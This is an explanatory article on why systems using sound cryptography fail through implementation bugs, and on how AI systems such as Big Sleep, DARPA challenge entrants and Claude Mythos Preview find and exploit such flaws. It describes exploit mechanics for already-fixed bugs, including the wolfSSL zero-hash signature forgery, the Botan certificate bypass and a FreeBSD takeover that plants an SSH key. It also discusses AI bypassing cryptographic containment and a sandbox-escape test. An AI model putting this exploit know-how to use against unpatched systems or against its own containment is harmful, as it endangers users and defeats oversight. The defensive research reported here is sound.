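# AI and the implementation bugs that get past sound cryptography

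## Why do systems built on sound cryptography still get broken?

Cryptography uses mathematics to keep data secret and to let people check where it came from. Banks, phones, websites and governments rely on a small set of cryptographic algorithms, the mathematical methods for encrypting, signing or authenticating data. An algorithm is sound, as the term is used here, if it has no known practical attack when a program carries it out as specified. Attackers still get into systems that use sound algorithms, often through an implementation bug, which is a mistake in the program that carries out or uses the algorithm rather than in the algorithm itself. Security researchers have made this point since the 1990s, but it matters more now that AI systems can search software for such bugs. Attackers who find enough bugs this way may not need to attack the mathematics.

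### What encryption, signatures and certificates guarantee

Encryption turns readable data, or plaintext, into ciphertext that only the holder of the right key can turn back. In symmetric encryption, both sides share one secret key. The usual algorithm is AES, a standard since 2001, with keys of at least 128 bits. A 128-bit key has 2^128 possible values, and a machine that tried a trillion per second would need about ten billion billion years to try them all. Each added bit doubles the attacker's work but adds very little to the defender's, an imbalance that the security technologist Bruce Schneier describes in *The Intersection of Encryption and AI* (2026).

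Public-key cryptography lets two strangers communicate secretly without already sharing a key. The recipient has a public key, which anyone may use to encrypt a message, and a private key, which is needed to decrypt it. In RSA, which dates from the 1970s, the public key contains a number n, the product of two large secret primes p and q. The sender raises the message m to a public power e and keeps the remainder after dividing by n, so the ciphertext is c = m^e mod n. The recipient recovers the message with a private power d, as m = c^d mod n. Anyone who knows p and q can work out d. Multiplying the primes is quick, but nobody has published a practical way for ordinary computers to recover them from a large enough n. Nobody has proved that no such way exists, and AI Frontiers' *AI Could End Encryption as We Know It* lists the basic security of public-key encryption among the open problems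 of mathematics.

The mathematics deserves more confidence for some algorithms than for others. The cryptographer Matthew Green, in *Some notes about Anthropic's new results* (2026), calls symmetric ciphers "very messy and robust" and expects them to hold up well. Public-key algorithms rest on a handful of problems that are conjectured to be hard, and Green thinks too few people have worked on them for anyone to be certain that no better attack exists.

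To create a digital signature, the signer uses a private key to compute a short value from a message, and anyone with the matching public key can check it. A valid signature shows that someone who held the private key signed exactly this message, but it doesn't keep the message secret or show whose key it was. A certificate is a signed statement, usually from an organisation that browsers and phones already trust, that a public key belongs to a named website or party. Without certificates, an attacker sitting between a customer and a bank could give the customer the attacker's own public key, read everything, and re-encrypt it before passing it on to the bank. The encryption would work correctly throughout this man-in-the-middle attack. TLS, the protocol behind secure web connections, combines all of these tools. The browser checks the server's certificate and signature, the two sides agree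 on a fresh key, and symmetric encryption then protects the traffic.

Each guarantee requires a hard underlying problem, keys that are unpredictable and stay secret, and software that runs the checks. Only the hardness of the problem is a question of mathematics.

### The algorithm, the code and the rest of the system

If the algorithm fails, every program that uses it is exposed, however well its programmers did their work. The old cipher DES is an example. Its keys are so short that by 2014 a public service could crack one within a day for under $100, according to Lazar, Chen and colleagues (2014), in *Why does cryptographic software fail?*

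The code that implements an algorithm can be flawed even when the algorithm is sound. Most programmers do not write this code themselves but call a cryptographic library such as OpenSSL, which encrypts, signs and verifies data for many programs. Random number generation is a common weak point. As Schneier pointed out in *Risks of Relying on Cryptography* (1999), a program that generates keys badly produces fewer possible keys than it should, and an attacker can search the smaller set without breaking the algorithm. In *Discovering cryptographic weaknesses*, Anthropic, the developer of the Claude models, distinguishes the coding errors Claude found in cryptographic libraries from the mathematical flaws Claude later found in algorithms.

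Systems can also fail in the parts around the cryptography. Somebody has to read the message, so plaintext exists somewhere, and a program that decrypts needs the key in its memory. *Security Pitfalls in Cryptography* (Schneier, 1998) describes products that left plaintext on the hard drive in temporary files, and one whose password window kept the password in memory after the user closed it. An intruder who controls a phone can read its messages after the phone has decrypted them.

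Apple's "goto fail" bug, disclosed in February 2014, shows that a single duplicated line of code can defeat sound cryptography. When an iPhone or Mac opened a TLS connection, its software had to verify a signature from the server. The code first ran several preparatory steps, each followed by an instruction to jump to an exit labelled "fail" if the step had returned an error. One of those jumps appeared twice, probably because of a copy-and-paste mistake. The "if" did not cover the duplicate, so the program always jumped past the line that verified the signature. The error variable still held the value for "no error" from the previous step, so the program treated the signature as valid. For more than a year, anyone able to intercept the connection could impersonate a secure website to these devices.

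"Goto fail" was a logic bug. The program ran without crashing but broke a rule it existed to enforce. Lazar and colleagues observe that ordinary testing tends to miss such bugs because they cause no crash and may need a carefully built input to trigger them. A compiler warning about unreachable code would have been enough to catch this one. Steven Bellovin's *Doing Crypto*, written in April 2014, advised programmers to invent nothing, use ordinary care, and take special care around cryptographic code.

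### From cash machines to Shamir's third law

The classic evidence that attackers bypass cryptography comes from bank fraud. Ross Anderson, a Cambridge security researcher, advised in court cases over "phantom withdrawals", in which British customers denied making cash machine withdrawals that appeared in their bank's records. The machines relied on encryption to protect customers' PINs, and their designers had borrowed the military's picture of an attacker, a skilled opponent who might break codes or tamper with messages in transit. In *Why Cryptosystems Fail* (1994), Anderson reported that only two of hundreds of documented failures involved such attacks. In one, a telephone engineer in Japan recorded card data and PINs from a phone line. In the other, technicians reprogrammed a communications processor to approve every withdrawal at a machine where their accomplices were waiting.

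The main causes of phantom withdrawals were program bugs, cards stolen from the post and theft by bank staff. One of the largest London banks wrote the encrypted PIN on the card's magnetic strip. Criminals found they could change the account number on their own card to a victim's and then withdraw the victim's money with their own PIN, without decrypting anything.

Anderson's sample consists of cases that happened to surface through litigation, the technical literature, and interviews with former bank employees and criminals, so it cannot be used to estimate how common such failures were. The cases also concern petty crime. Anderson notes that codebreaking had mattered a great deal in the Second World War, and that governments had kept secret almost everything about their own cryptographic failures since 1945.

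Schneier, whose consulting firm broke security products for a living, wrote in 1998 that it could "almost always find attacks that bypass the algorithms altogether". A year later he gave the example of a researcher who had defeated RSA's protection of messages by exploiting how a common standard formatted them, which broke the security of RSA "without breaking RSA". He was referring to published, well-studied algorithms, and found that the secret ones some vendors designed themselves were invariably weak.

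The best-known version of the claim, that cryptography is "typically bypassed, not penetrated", comes from Adi Shamir, the S in RSA. He made it in his lecture "Cryptology: A Status Report", given in San Diego on 8 June 2003 after he shared the 2002 Turing Award; *2002 Turing Award Lecture Available Online*, a notice of the recordings, gives the title and date. It is the third of three "laws of security" on a slide reproduced in Financial Cryptography's *Turing Lecture by Adi Shamir* (2004). According to Kabay's *RSA founders give perspective on cryptography* (2004), Shamir based the claim on knowing of no major security failure in which the attackers had got in by heavy-duty cryptanalysis, the mathematical analysis of ciphers.

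The idea predates the 2003 lecture. In Gillogly and Syverson's *Notes on Crypto '95 invited talks by R. Morris and A. Shamir* (1995), Syverson, writing from memory, quotes Shamir as telling an audience that "even bad crypto is usually the strong part of the system". A later talk, covered in Threatpost's *‘Fully Secure Systems Don’t Exist’*, turned the observation into a forecast that cryptography won't be broken but will be bypassed. The 2003 version is more careful, because Shamir also predicted then that attackers would succeed against some public-key schemes and key sizes within a few years.

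### What the vulnerability counts show

Lazar and colleagues later went beyond anecdotes by counting bugs in the CVE catalogue, the public list of known software vulnerabilities. They took the 337 entries from January 2011 to May 2014 labelled "Cryptographic Issues" and dropped 68, mostly bugs that could only crash a service. Of the remaining 269, 46 (17%) were in libraries and 223 (83%) were in applications.

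| Mistake | In applications | In libraries |
|---|---|---|
| Data not encrypted at all | 79 | 0 |
| Certificates checked poorly or not at all | 42 | 0 |
| Weak or obsolete cipher | 35 | 2 |
| Key written into the program | 25 | 1 |
| Faulty authentication logic | 22 | 10 |
| Poor random numbers | 18 | 7 |
| Weak keys | 2 | 6 |
| Errors in the encryption code | 0 | 5 |
| Side channels (leaks through timing and the like) | 0 | 15 |

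The paper's summary overstates the finding by describing the 83% as misuses of cryptographic libraries. In 79 cases the application had left data unencrypted, so there was no library call to get wrong. Excluding those cases raises the share of bugs in libraries to 24%. Another 37 entries involve a weak or obsolete cipher, so the cryptography itself was unsound. The count also gives every bug equal weight, although an application bug harms one program and a library bug can harm hundreds. A certificate-checking error in the GnuTLS library, which came to light within two weeks of "goto fail", had gone unnoticed for more than ten years.

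Lazar and colleagues left out Heartbleed, the most famous library bug of the period, because they started from the "Cryptographic Issues" label. Heartbleed was a memory-safety bug, a flaw that lets a program read or write memory it should not touch. OpenSSL did not check the length of a request, so attackers could read private memory from the servers behind as many as 66% of websites.

In *You Really Shouldn't Roll Your Own Crypto*, Blessing, Specter and Weitzner (2021) studied flaws of every kind in cryptographic libraries. They collected 312 CVE entries from 2010 to 2020 for eight libraries written in C or C++, languages that leave memory handling largely to the programmer. Memory-safety problems made up 37.2% of the flaws and cryptographic ones 27.2%. Among the most severe flaws, the cryptographic share fell to between 3.6% and 11.1%, depending on the scoring system. In *Cryptography in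 the Wild* (2024), the published successor to this study, the same researchers covered more libraries and found that memory-safety problems caused or worsened 48.4% of the flaws in C and C++ code. Across all libraries, cryptographic design and implementation errors made up 27.5% of the flaws, and side channels another 19.4%.

Most of the flaws these studies label "cryptographic" are programmers' errors, such as poor randomness or bad key handling, so the 27% does not measure how often the mathematics failed. The figure may also exclude some bugs like "goto fail", because the 2021 list of cryptographic labels does not include improper signature verification.

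*Crypto is Fine. The Code is Not* (2026), from the code-scanning company Semgrep, ranks the types of cryptographic failure in GitHub's database of security advisories. The two largest groups are improper signature verification and the use of a broken or risky algorithm. Semgrep's example of improper verification is a financial signing library that used ECDSA, in which a signature is a pair of numbers, r and s. The verifier computes a value from r, s and the public key, and accepts the signature if the result equals r. If an attacker sent zero for both numbers, both sides of the comparison were zero, and the library accepted the signature for any message. A four-line check that both numbers were in the permitted range fixed the bug. The broken-algorithm group fits the article's title less well, because a program that relies on a broken algorithm has a problem with its cryptography as well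 as its code.

The catalogues behind all of these counts list flaws in products, so they are a poor place to look for failures of algorithms, and they record what people reported, not what attackers used. Reporting habits also vary enormously. Blessing and colleagues found 153 entries for OpenSSL and one for BoringSSL, Google's offshoot of the same code, and confirmed from the project's own records that the true BoringSSL figure was substantially higher. The counts therefore don't measure how much more often code fails than mathematics does. They do show that serious flaws keep appearing in heavily used cryptographic code, at roughly one known vulnerability for every thousand lines added to OpenSSL. Across three libraries, the median flaw stayed open to attack for at least 4.18 years.

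### The argument applied to advanced AI

Some people hope cryptography can limit AI. The investment firm Pebblebed has argued for surrounding AI with obstacles built from computationally hard problems, which there is strong reason to think no entity, "no matter how smart, can efficiently solve". Skeptics reply that an AI would bypass the hard problem, as the cash-machine thieves did.

Schneier comes closest to making that reply. In June 2026 he contrasted the mathematical advantage of cryptography's defenders with the fragility of software, and wrote that AI "has demonstrated a superhuman ability to find vulnerabilities in software". He did not conclude that attackers will win, and he expected AI to become similarly good at writing patches. The AI researcher Steve Omohundro wants infrastructure that is safe against AI attacks. He treats software without security holes and cryptography without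 mathematical weaknesses as separate requirements, alongside hardware that leaks nothing and people whom an AI cannot manipulate. Neither sets out the argument step by step, so the version below is a reconstruction.

1. A sound cryptographic algorithm may hold even against a very capable AI.
2. The systems that use the algorithm depend on code, and deployed code contains flaws. Some of them expose keys or plaintext, or let an attacker skip a check.
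3. Advanced AI can find and exploit such flaws cheaply.
4. Therefore the strength of the algorithm does not bound what an AI can reach.

The argument assumes, for the sake of discussion, that the cryptographic algorithm is sound. If an AI could break the algorithm too, the conclusion would be stronger. There is good evidence that the code is flawed, at least in widely used C and C++ libraries and the applications around them. Whether AI finds these flaws cheaply is an empirical question, and the answer has changed a great deal since 2024.

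An AI can get into a particular system only if that system has a flaw that is unpatched at the time of the attack, that the AI can reach, and that exposes something useful, even if the algorithm itself sets no upper limit on what the AI can do. A bug that crashes a server, for example, does not reveal its keys. People have already found the catalogued flaws and fixed most of them, so an attacker needs either a target that has not been updated or a zero-day, a vulnerability that the software's maintainers do not yet know about.

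## How well can AI find flaws in software?

Before language models, fuzzing was the main automated way to look for zero-days. A fuzzer runs a program repeatedly on generated inputs and watches for crashes. Most fuzzers begin with a few valid examples and change them at random. When a changed input makes the program run code it has not run before, the fuzzer keeps that input and builds on it. Many memory-safety bugs do damage without a visible crash, so developers often add a checking tool such as AddressSanitizer, which stops the program as soon as it touches memory it should not.

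Somebody also has to write a harness, a small program that passes the fuzzer's inputs to the code under test. The fuzzer cannot reach code that no harness calls, and it cannot detect a logic bug like "goto fail", which causes no crash. It can also miss a bug in a line of code it does reach, because the same line can behave differently under different settings. For example, Google (2024) reports that a new harness exposed another vulnerability in a function of cJSON, a library that reads a common data format, even though a human-written harness already fuzzed that function.

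A language model can read source code and reason about it. *Assessing Claude Mythos Preview's cybersecurity capabilities* (Carlini, Cheng and colleagues, 2026) describes a set-up in which Anthropic's researchers put a program and its source code on an isolated machine and asked the model, in effect, to "find a security vulnerability in this program". The model reads the code, forms a hypothesis about where a flaw might be, and runs the program to test it, sometimes with a debugger. It repeats this until it gives up or produces a report with an input that triggers the flaw. For a large project, the model first scores every file from 1 to 5 for how likely it is to contain an interesting bug. Separate copies of the model then examine one file each, starting with the highest scores, and a final copy discards reports that are wrong or trivial.

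The two methods can be combined, since a model can write the harness that a fuzzer needs. Google tried both approaches in 2024.

### Google's finds in 2024

Big Sleep is an AI agent built by Google DeepMind and Project Zero, Google's team of vulnerability researchers. In early October 2024, the team reported a flaw the agent had found in SQLite, a database engine. Google Project Zero (2024) believed this was the first public case of an AI agent finding a previously unknown, exploitable memory-safety bug in widely used software.

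The team borrowed a method from human attackers, who often study old fixes because the same kind of mistake may survive elsewhere in the code. It gave the agent, which ran on Gemini 1.5 Pro, a series of recent changes to SQLite and asked it to look for related problems. The successful run started from a change to how SQLite handles search conditions. The agent produced a vague hypothesis that the program might mishandle some of these conditions. Its first test failed because it relied on a module missing from that copy of SQLite. The agent then switched to a built-in feature that generates a series of numbers and wrote a query that crashed the program.

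SQLite identifies a table's columns by number but uses −1 to mean the row's own ID. The bug was in a function that did not allow for this, so it computed a position of −2 in a list and wrote to memory just before the list began. In a released version, this would have corrupted an address that the program used next, which an attacker could probably have exploited. The agent explained the bug clearly only after it had seen the crash, and the bug was only loosely related to the change the agent had started from. SQLite's developers fixed the bug on the day they received the report, before it reached an official release.

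A one-line query was enough to trigger the bug, so Project Zero asked why fuzzing had missed it. One existing harness left out the number-series feature, and another used an older version of the function that didn't have the bug. The team then ran AFL, a popular fuzzer, on a suitable version for 150 CPU-hours and still did not find it. But AFL is poorly suited to database queries, because SQLite immediately rejects most randomly changed queries. Project Zero thought a fuzzer designed for the target would probably be at least as effective as Big Sleep.

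Google's other project used models to improve fuzzing. Its OSS-Fuzz service had found and helped fix more than 11,000 vulnerabilities in open-source software over eight years. Google had language models write new harnesses, correct them when they failed to compile or run, and sort through the resulting crashes. By November 2024 the new harnesses had reached more than 370,000 lines of previously untested code across 272 projects. The fuzzer used them to find 26 new vulnerabilities in projects that Google had already fuzzed for hundreds of thousands of hours.

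One of the 26, CVE-2024-9143, was in the cryptographic library OpenSSL and had probably been there for two decades. Google says the harnesses people had written could not have found it. Some elliptic-curve cryptography does its arithmetic on polynomials and uses one fixed polynomial to keep the results within bounds. The algorithm was sound, but OpenSSL's low-level functions failed to reject certain invalid polynomials, which could make the program read or write outside an array. OpenSSL (2024) rated the bug's severity "Low" because the protocols it knew of either allow only standard curves or encode custom ones in a format that cannot represent the invalid polynomials. An attacker could not trigger the bug with a website's certificate, for example.

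### The AI Cyber Challenge

The US military research agency DARPA ran a two-year contest, the AI Cyber Challenge, for systems that find and repair flaws without human help. The seven finalists competed in August 2025. The organisers planted flaws in copies of real open-source projects. Most of the flaws were modelled on old bugs but newly written, so that a language model could not simply reproduce an answer from its training data. A system earned points for submitting an input that triggered a flaw, and more points for a patch that removed the flaw and left the program working.

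According to DARPA's *AI Cyber Challenge marks pivotal inflection point for cyber defense* (2025), the systems found 54 of the 63 planted flaws (86%) and patched 43 (68%), up from 37% and 25% in the semifinal a year earlier. DARPA first announced 70 planted flaws and later corrected the number, so some early accounts give a lower success rate. The systems also found 18 real flaws that nobody had planted, and produced patches for 11. Each task, a piece of software that could contain several flaws or none, cost about $152 on average. Team Atlanta, a group from Georgia Tech, Samsung Research and two South Korean universities, won the $4 million first prize. The security firms Trail of Bits and Theori came second and third.

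It is harder to judge how much of this was due to AI, because the systems combined language models with fuzzers and other established tools. In *SoK*, Zhang, Park and colleagues (2026) tested an ordinary fuzzer on the planted flaws. It found 34 of the 63, so more than half did not require a language model. The fuzzer found 30 of the 40 flaws in C programs but only 4 of the 23 in Java, where triggering a flaw more often requires carefully structured input. The test was generous, though, because the researchers pointed the fuzzer at the right harness each time and counted a flaw as found if any of three runs succeeded.

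Reliability also strongly affected the ranking. Team Atlanta scored nearly 80% more than the runner-up, mostly because its system kept working for the whole 143 hours while those of two close rivals stopped partway through. Zhang and colleagues estimate that a system that reliably applied standard techniques would have finished in the top three.

### Claude Mythos Preview and its successors

By early 2026, general-purpose models were finding serious flaws in heavily tested software. Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6 found 22 vulnerabilities in the Firefox browser in February, more than all sources combined had reported in any month of 2025. Mozilla, which makes Firefox, rated 14 of them high-severity. Opus 4.6 was much worse at writing exploits, which are working attacks that use a flaw.

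Anthropic announced Claude Mythos Preview on 7 April 2026 and withheld it from general release because of its ability to find and exploit software vulnerabilities. It gave access to large technology companies and to more than 40 other organisations that maintain important software. In *Project Glasswing* (2026), its announcement of the access programme, Anthropic wrote that AI models could now surpass "all but the most skilled humans" at finding and exploiting vulnerabilities.

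The most quoted evidence comes from a test on Firefox. Anthropic gave Mythos Preview crashes that Opus 4.6 had already found and asked it to turn them into attacks that could read and copy a secret file. It succeeded 181 times, compared with twice for Opus 4.6. The test left out the browser's sandbox, which stops a compromised web page from reaching the rest of the computer. According to Anthropic's system card, the technical document published with the model, the 181 successes came from 250 attempts and almost all used the same two bugs, so there were far fewer than 181 distinct ways in. When Anthropic repeated the test without those two bugs, the share of complete successes fell from 72.4% to 4.4%, according to *Firefox 147*, an online summary of the system card's charts. Mythos Preview could still use four different bugs, while Opus 4.6 could use one.

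In a broader test, Carlini and colleagues ran each model on about a thousand open-source projects from OSS-Fuzz. The models had one attempt at each of roughly 7,000 entry points, the places where outside data enters a program, and the worst crash they caused was graded from 1 (a basic crash) to 5 (complete control of what the program does next). Opus 4.6 and a smaller model, Sonnet 4.6, each caused roughly 250 to 275 crashes in the two lowest grades and one at grade 3. Mythos Preview caused 595 in those lowest grades and took complete control of ten fully patched programs. Ten in 7,000 is a low success rate for a single attempt, but software can repeat such attempts at little expense.

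A thousand AI runs on OpenBSD, an operating system known for its security, cost under $20,000 in total and turned up several dozen findings. The most serious was a 27-year-old bug that let an attacker crash any OpenBSD machine that answered ordinary internet connections. OpenBSD kept a list of gaps in the data that the other machine had confirmed receiving. One branch of the code went wrong only if a number was both below the start of a gap and above the highest confirmed byte, which looks impossible. But OpenBSD compared these 32-bit numbers by subtracting them, and it did not check that the number was in a sensible range. If an attacker chose a number about 2^31 away, the subtraction overflowed and both comparisons came out true. The run that found the bug cost under $50, but nobody could have known in advance which of the thousand it would be.

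Mythos Preview also found a 16-year-old bug in FFmpeg, a video-processing library, in a line of code that automated tests had run five million times. The tests had never tried the input that triggers the bug, a frame divided into 65,536 slices. Real frames have only a handful. Carlini and colleagues did not consider the bug critical and thought it would be hard to exploit.

The researchers also gave Mythos Preview a list of 100 Linux flaws from 2024 and 2025 that maintainers had already fixed. The model picked 40 that looked exploitable and wrote working attacks for more than half of them. One attack took less than a day and cost under $2,000. Both attacks that Anthropic published need a permission that is disabled on most well-secured machines.

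The system card reports that outside testers found Mythos Preview to be the first model to complete one simulated attack on a corporate network, a task that would take an expert more than ten hours. The simulation had no active defenders. The model failed on a second simulation, which involved industrial control equipment, and found no new way out of a properly configured and updated sandbox.

Anthropic rates Claude Mythos 5.1 and its more restricted version, Claude Fable 5.1, as at least as good as their predecessor, Mythos 5, across its internal security tests. It rates Claude Opus 5 well behind Mythos 5 at exploiting flaws but ahead of the earlier Opus 4.8 at finding them. Anthropic lets any user search source code for vulnerabilities with Opus 5, an ability it previously confined to vetted organisations. In April 2026, OpenAI also judged its GPT-5.4-Cyber model too dangerous for general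 release.

### The dispute over false alarms

Nearly all the evidence about Mythos Preview comes from Anthropic, the company that sells it. In *Mythos and Cybersecurity*, an April 2026 essay on Schneier on Security, Schneier and David Lie complained that Anthropic had shown the public a "highlight reel". They wanted to know how often the model had flagged code that was fine. Other researchers had found that models able to detect nearly every real bug also reported plausible but imaginary ones in correct code. Skilled people would still need to check the output of a model that did this.

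Anthropic's main evidence on this point came from outside security contractors it hired to review 198 of the model's reports. The contractors gave the same severity rating as the model in 89% of cases and came within one level in 98%. This is good evidence that the model could tell serious flaws from minor ones in those reports. It does not give the false alarm rate that Schneier and Lie asked for, because Anthropic had already filtered the reports, and agreement about severity does not measure the share of raw findings that were real. A review of reports also cannot show how many flaws the model missed.

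We can partly measure how well AI finds memory-safety bugs because AddressSanitizer can confirm them mechanically. A report with a working test input is therefore very unlikely to be a false alarm. Carlini and colleagues say that Mozilla confirmed all 112 Firefox bugs that they found with Opus 4.6 and reported. They also acknowledge that no such check exists for logic bugs, where someone has to decide what the program was supposed to do. Many of the most damaging errors in cryptographic code are logic bugs.

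eWeek's *Anthropic Mythos Finds 23,019 Vulnerability Candidates as Patching Lags* reports on a later, larger review. By May 2026, Anthropic and outside firms had checked 1,752 findings that the model rated high or critical. Of these, 1,587 (91%) were real and 1,094 (62%) deserved a high or critical rating, so the model exaggerated severity more often than the first 198 reports had suggested. On its disclosure dashboard, Anthropic (2026) reported that by 2 November outside firms had reviewed 6,376 findings from its Claude models and judged 94.2% valid.

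That is a low rate of false alarms, but the 94.2% includes real bugs that other people had already reported and bugs that maintainers are unlikely to fix because they pose little danger in practice. The firms had seen only about a sixth of the 37,966 candidates, and Anthropic sends them the ones that look most serious first, so the rate among the other 31,590 could be different. Results also vary by project. According to the website Live in the Future, the maintainer of curl, a widely used tool for transferring data, confirmed only one of five vulnerabilities that Mythos reported, and that one was minor. Five reports are too few to outweigh thousands, but curl's maintainer knows the code far better than a hired reviewer would.

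In June, Schneier (2026) accepted in *Anthropic's Project Glasswing Update* that Mythos was finding many vulnerabilities, some of them dangerous, but he still denied that it was better at this than other models. He also found it "weird" that almost none of them had been patched. By November the dashboard listed 629 patches for 5,087 reported flaws, about 12%. Anthropic says it reports fewer flaws than its models find because human checking is slow, but that does not explain why most of the reported flaws remain unpatched. An attacker who independently finds one of these unpatched flaws might be able to use it to break in.

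The OSS-Fuzz and SQLite results, the Firefox fixes and the patches on the dashboard establish that AI finds real, previously unknown flaws in well-tested software. People now disagree mostly about how much better Mythos is than its rivals and how much human checking its output needs.

### How ordinary flaws expose encrypted data

Only 17 of the 95 CVE entries public on Anthropic's dashboard in early November 2026 are for flaws in cryptographic libraries, 13 of them in wolfSSL. The rest are in software such as office programs, remote-desktop programs and operating systems. The list leaves out flaws that Anthropic has not yet made public, so the true proportion may differ.

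Flaws in other software can undermine encryption by giving an attacker control of a machine that holds keys or readable data. Mythos Preview found and exploited a 17-year-old flaw of this kind in FreeBSD, an operating system used on servers, with no human help after the initial request. FreeBSD's file-sharing service copied up to 400 bytes from a network message into a space that held only 96. Anyone on the internet could send a message that overwrote the memory beyond that space and take over the server without a password. The exploit then added the attacker's own public key to the list of keys allowed to log in as administrator over SSH, the standard protocol for encrypted remote access. SSH would then correctly verify the attacker's signature and let the attacker in.

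Working with the researchers, Mythos Preview turned a browser flaw into an attack that let a malicious website read data belonging to a different site, such as the victim's bank. The attack reads the data after the browser has decrypted it, so TLS doesn't prevent it.

Many of the flaws are less serious. The OpenBSD bug, for instance, only causes a crash. In the Linux kernel, the core of the operating system, Mythos Preview found many flaws that an attacker could trigger over a network. But after several thousand scans it had not managed to exploit any of them remotely, because the kernel has several layers of defence. Its successful Linux attacks gave full control only to someone who already had an ordinary account on the machine, and they often had to combine two to four flaws.

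## What flaws has AI found in cryptographic libraries?

In 2024, Google's AI-written fuzzing harnesses exposed CVE-2024-9143, a memory error in OpenSSL. Fuzzers can detect memory errors, but they miss logic bugs like "goto fail", which account for many other flaws in cryptographic libraries.

### Finding bugs that cause no crash

Logic bugs are hard to recognise because they often break rules that nobody wrote down. Anthropic's *Finding logic bugs without general-purpose bug oracles* (2026) tested four ways of using language models on this problem. The researchers collected 21 logic bugs disclosed between 2016 and 2026 and gave Claude Mythos 5 the code as it stood before each fix. They counted a bug as found if the model submitted an input that produced different results in the faulty and fixed versions.

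*Anthropic's AI bug tests uncover previously undisclosed flaws* (Pogorelec, 2026) reports the scores. Given only the source code, the model found 11 of the 21 bugs by reviewing it. It found 8 by trying to prove the code correct and looking for places where the proof failed. AI-assisted fuzzing found none, and neither did symbolic execution, in which a tool treats a program's inputs as unknowns and solves for values that lead to a chosen piece of code.

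The researchers then told the model which rule each program was meant to obey. Code review now found 20 bugs, the attempted proofs found all 21, and fuzzing found one. In the symbolic execution trial, the model spotted 13 bugs by reading the code, but the tool could confirm only two of them. Most of the difficulty, then, was working out the rule. Published standards spell out many of the rules for cryptographic code, so a model might do better there than 11 out of 21. The study did not test this, because none of its bugs came from a cryptographic library. Nine were in the SQLite database, eight in the image library image-png, and four in the compression tools zstd and Brotli.

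Newer models did much better at reviewing code without being told the rule. Claude Sonnet 4.5 found one of the 21 bugs, Claude Opus 4.5 found five and Claude Mythos 5.2 found 15. All the bugs were public, so a model could have remembered some of them from its training data, but memory cannot explain all the results. The same runs also found 127 other bugs that appear to be new, according to Faisal (2026) in *Claude Found a Seven-Year Bug in the Rust Compiler*. In separate work, the researchers found a flaw in Caliptra, an open-source security component for chips, that could have let a compromised part of a chip run unverified firmware.

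### Two broken certificate checks

In March 2026, Claude found a flaw in wolfSSL, a library common in small connected devices, that let an attacker forge certificates. The flaw, CVE-2026-5194, was in the code that checks ECDSA signatures, the kind in Semgrep's example. An ECDSA public key is a point Q on an elliptic curve, a curve whose points can be added together and multiplied by whole numbers. Everyone using the same curve shares a starting point, G. To check a signature's two numbers, r and s, the verifier first hashes the message, reducing it to a short number e. It accepts the signature if

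x(s⁻¹·(e·G + r·Q)) = r

where x(…) means the horizontal coordinate of the resulting point, and s⁻¹ means division by s in the remainder arithmetic that the curve uses.

The message enters this equation only through e. If e is zero, the term e·G vanishes and the check becomes x(s⁻¹·r·Q) = r, which depends on the signature and the public key but not on the message. A signature that passes this shortened check therefore passes for any certificate contents, and an attacker can produce one without the private key.

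Anthropic's *ANT-2026-7DG11TPA*, the disclosure record for the flaw, explains how e could become zero. Each certificate has a label naming the algorithm that signed it. wolfSSL used this label to choose how to hash the certificate and the type of the issuer's key to choose how to verify the signature, but it never checked that the label and key type matched. For some labels the hashing step does nothing, because those algorithms handle hashing themselves. When such a label accompanied an ECDSA key, the verifier received a hash of length zero and converted it to e = 0. The code rejected hashes that were too long but set no minimum length.

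ECDSA itself was sound, since it requires the verifier to hash the message. But because of the missing check, an attacker able to intercept a connection could have impersonated any website to a program that used wolfSSL and trusted an issuer with an ECDSA key. The flaw affected only copies of wolfSSL with EdDSA or ML-DSA, two other signature algorithms, switched on. Both Claude and wolfSSL's maintainers rated it critical. The official description, in OSV's *CVE-2026-5194* (2026), is milder, citing "reduced security" if the attacker also knows the issuer's public key, but issuers publish those keys. Anthropic reported the flaw on 26 March and proposed rejecting mismatched algorithms and empty hashes. wolfSSL released a fix on 8 April.

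Claude found another way to forge certificates in Botan, a C++ library. Programs that use TLS keep a store of certificates they trust. Botan's "certificate_known" function checked only whether the store held a certificate with the same name and, where present, the same key identifier as the one it was given, and whoever creates a certificate can choose both. The function had seemed to check whether the given certificate itself was in the store.

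OSV's *CVE-2026-34580* (2026) traces the vulnerability to version 3.11.0, in which new code relied on the function's misleading name. If a website's certificate had the same name as a trusted one, Botan treated it as trusted. It then checked the certificate's signature against the key inside that same certificate instead of the real issuer's key. The entry gives the flaw a severity score of 9.3 out of 10, the same as the wolfSSL flaw. Anthropic proposed a one-line fix that compared the two certificates in full, and Botan released a patched version ten days after receiving the report.

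In Anthropic's *ANT-2026-2FETJP49*, a human researcher told the Botan maintainer that a language model had found the flaw and that he had confirmed it himself. He also gave the forged certificate to OpenSSL, which rejected it. Checking against a second library that follows the same standard is a useful way to confirm a logic bug that causes no crash, because the second library can show the correct result.

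### Who found the flaws in OpenSSL?

OpenSSL is a harder test, because people have audited and fuzzed it for decades. Much of the evidence comes from AISLE, a company that sells an AI system for finding and fixing vulnerabilities. The AI developer Cohere bought the company in November 2026. Readers can check AISLE's claims against OpenSSL's advisories, which list the people who reported each flaw.

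| OpenSSL release | Flaws fixed | Flaws crediting AISLE | OpenSSL's ratings of those flaws |
|---|---|---|---|
| September 2025 | 3 | 3 | 2 Moderate, 1 Low |
| January 2026 | 12 | 12 | 1 High, 1 Moderate, 10 Low |
| April 2026 | 7 | 5 | 5 Low |
| June 2026 | 18 | 2 | 1 Moderate, 1 Low |

FreeBSD (2025) credits all three September OpenSSL flaws to AISLE's Stanislav Fort, and BoringSSL's *OpenSSL Advisory* (2025) lists their ratings. The January credits come from Mraz (2026), in *OpenSSL Security Advisory [27th January 2026]*. Someone outside AISLE independently reported one of the 12 January flaws a month after AISLE did. AISLE, quoted in Schneier on Security's *AI Found Twelve New Vulnerabilities in OpenSSL* (2026), says it found 13 of the 14 OpenSSL flaws with 2025 CVE numbers and dates three of the January flaws to between 1998 and 2000.

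The advisories list who reported a flaw but not how much of the work an AI did. The main source for that is AISLE itself, which says that its "autonomous analyzer" found all 12 January flaws and that OpenSSL adopted the system's own fixes for five of them. AISLE also credits OpenSSL's maintainers with essential work in checking the findings and developing fixes.

The most serious January flaw, CVE-2025-15467, was a memory-safety bug in OpenSSL's code for reading CMS, a format for encrypted and signed messages such as secure email. A CMS message can include an initialisation vector, a value that makes each encryption different even when the key is the same. OpenSSL copied this value into a fixed amount of memory without checking that it would fit, so an attacker could send an oversized value to crash the program or perhaps run code on the machine. The attacker needed no key because the overflow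 happened before OpenSSL authenticated the message. Two weeks after the fix came out, a researcher at another company pointed out that the bug also affected another type of CMS message, and OpenSSL widened its warning.

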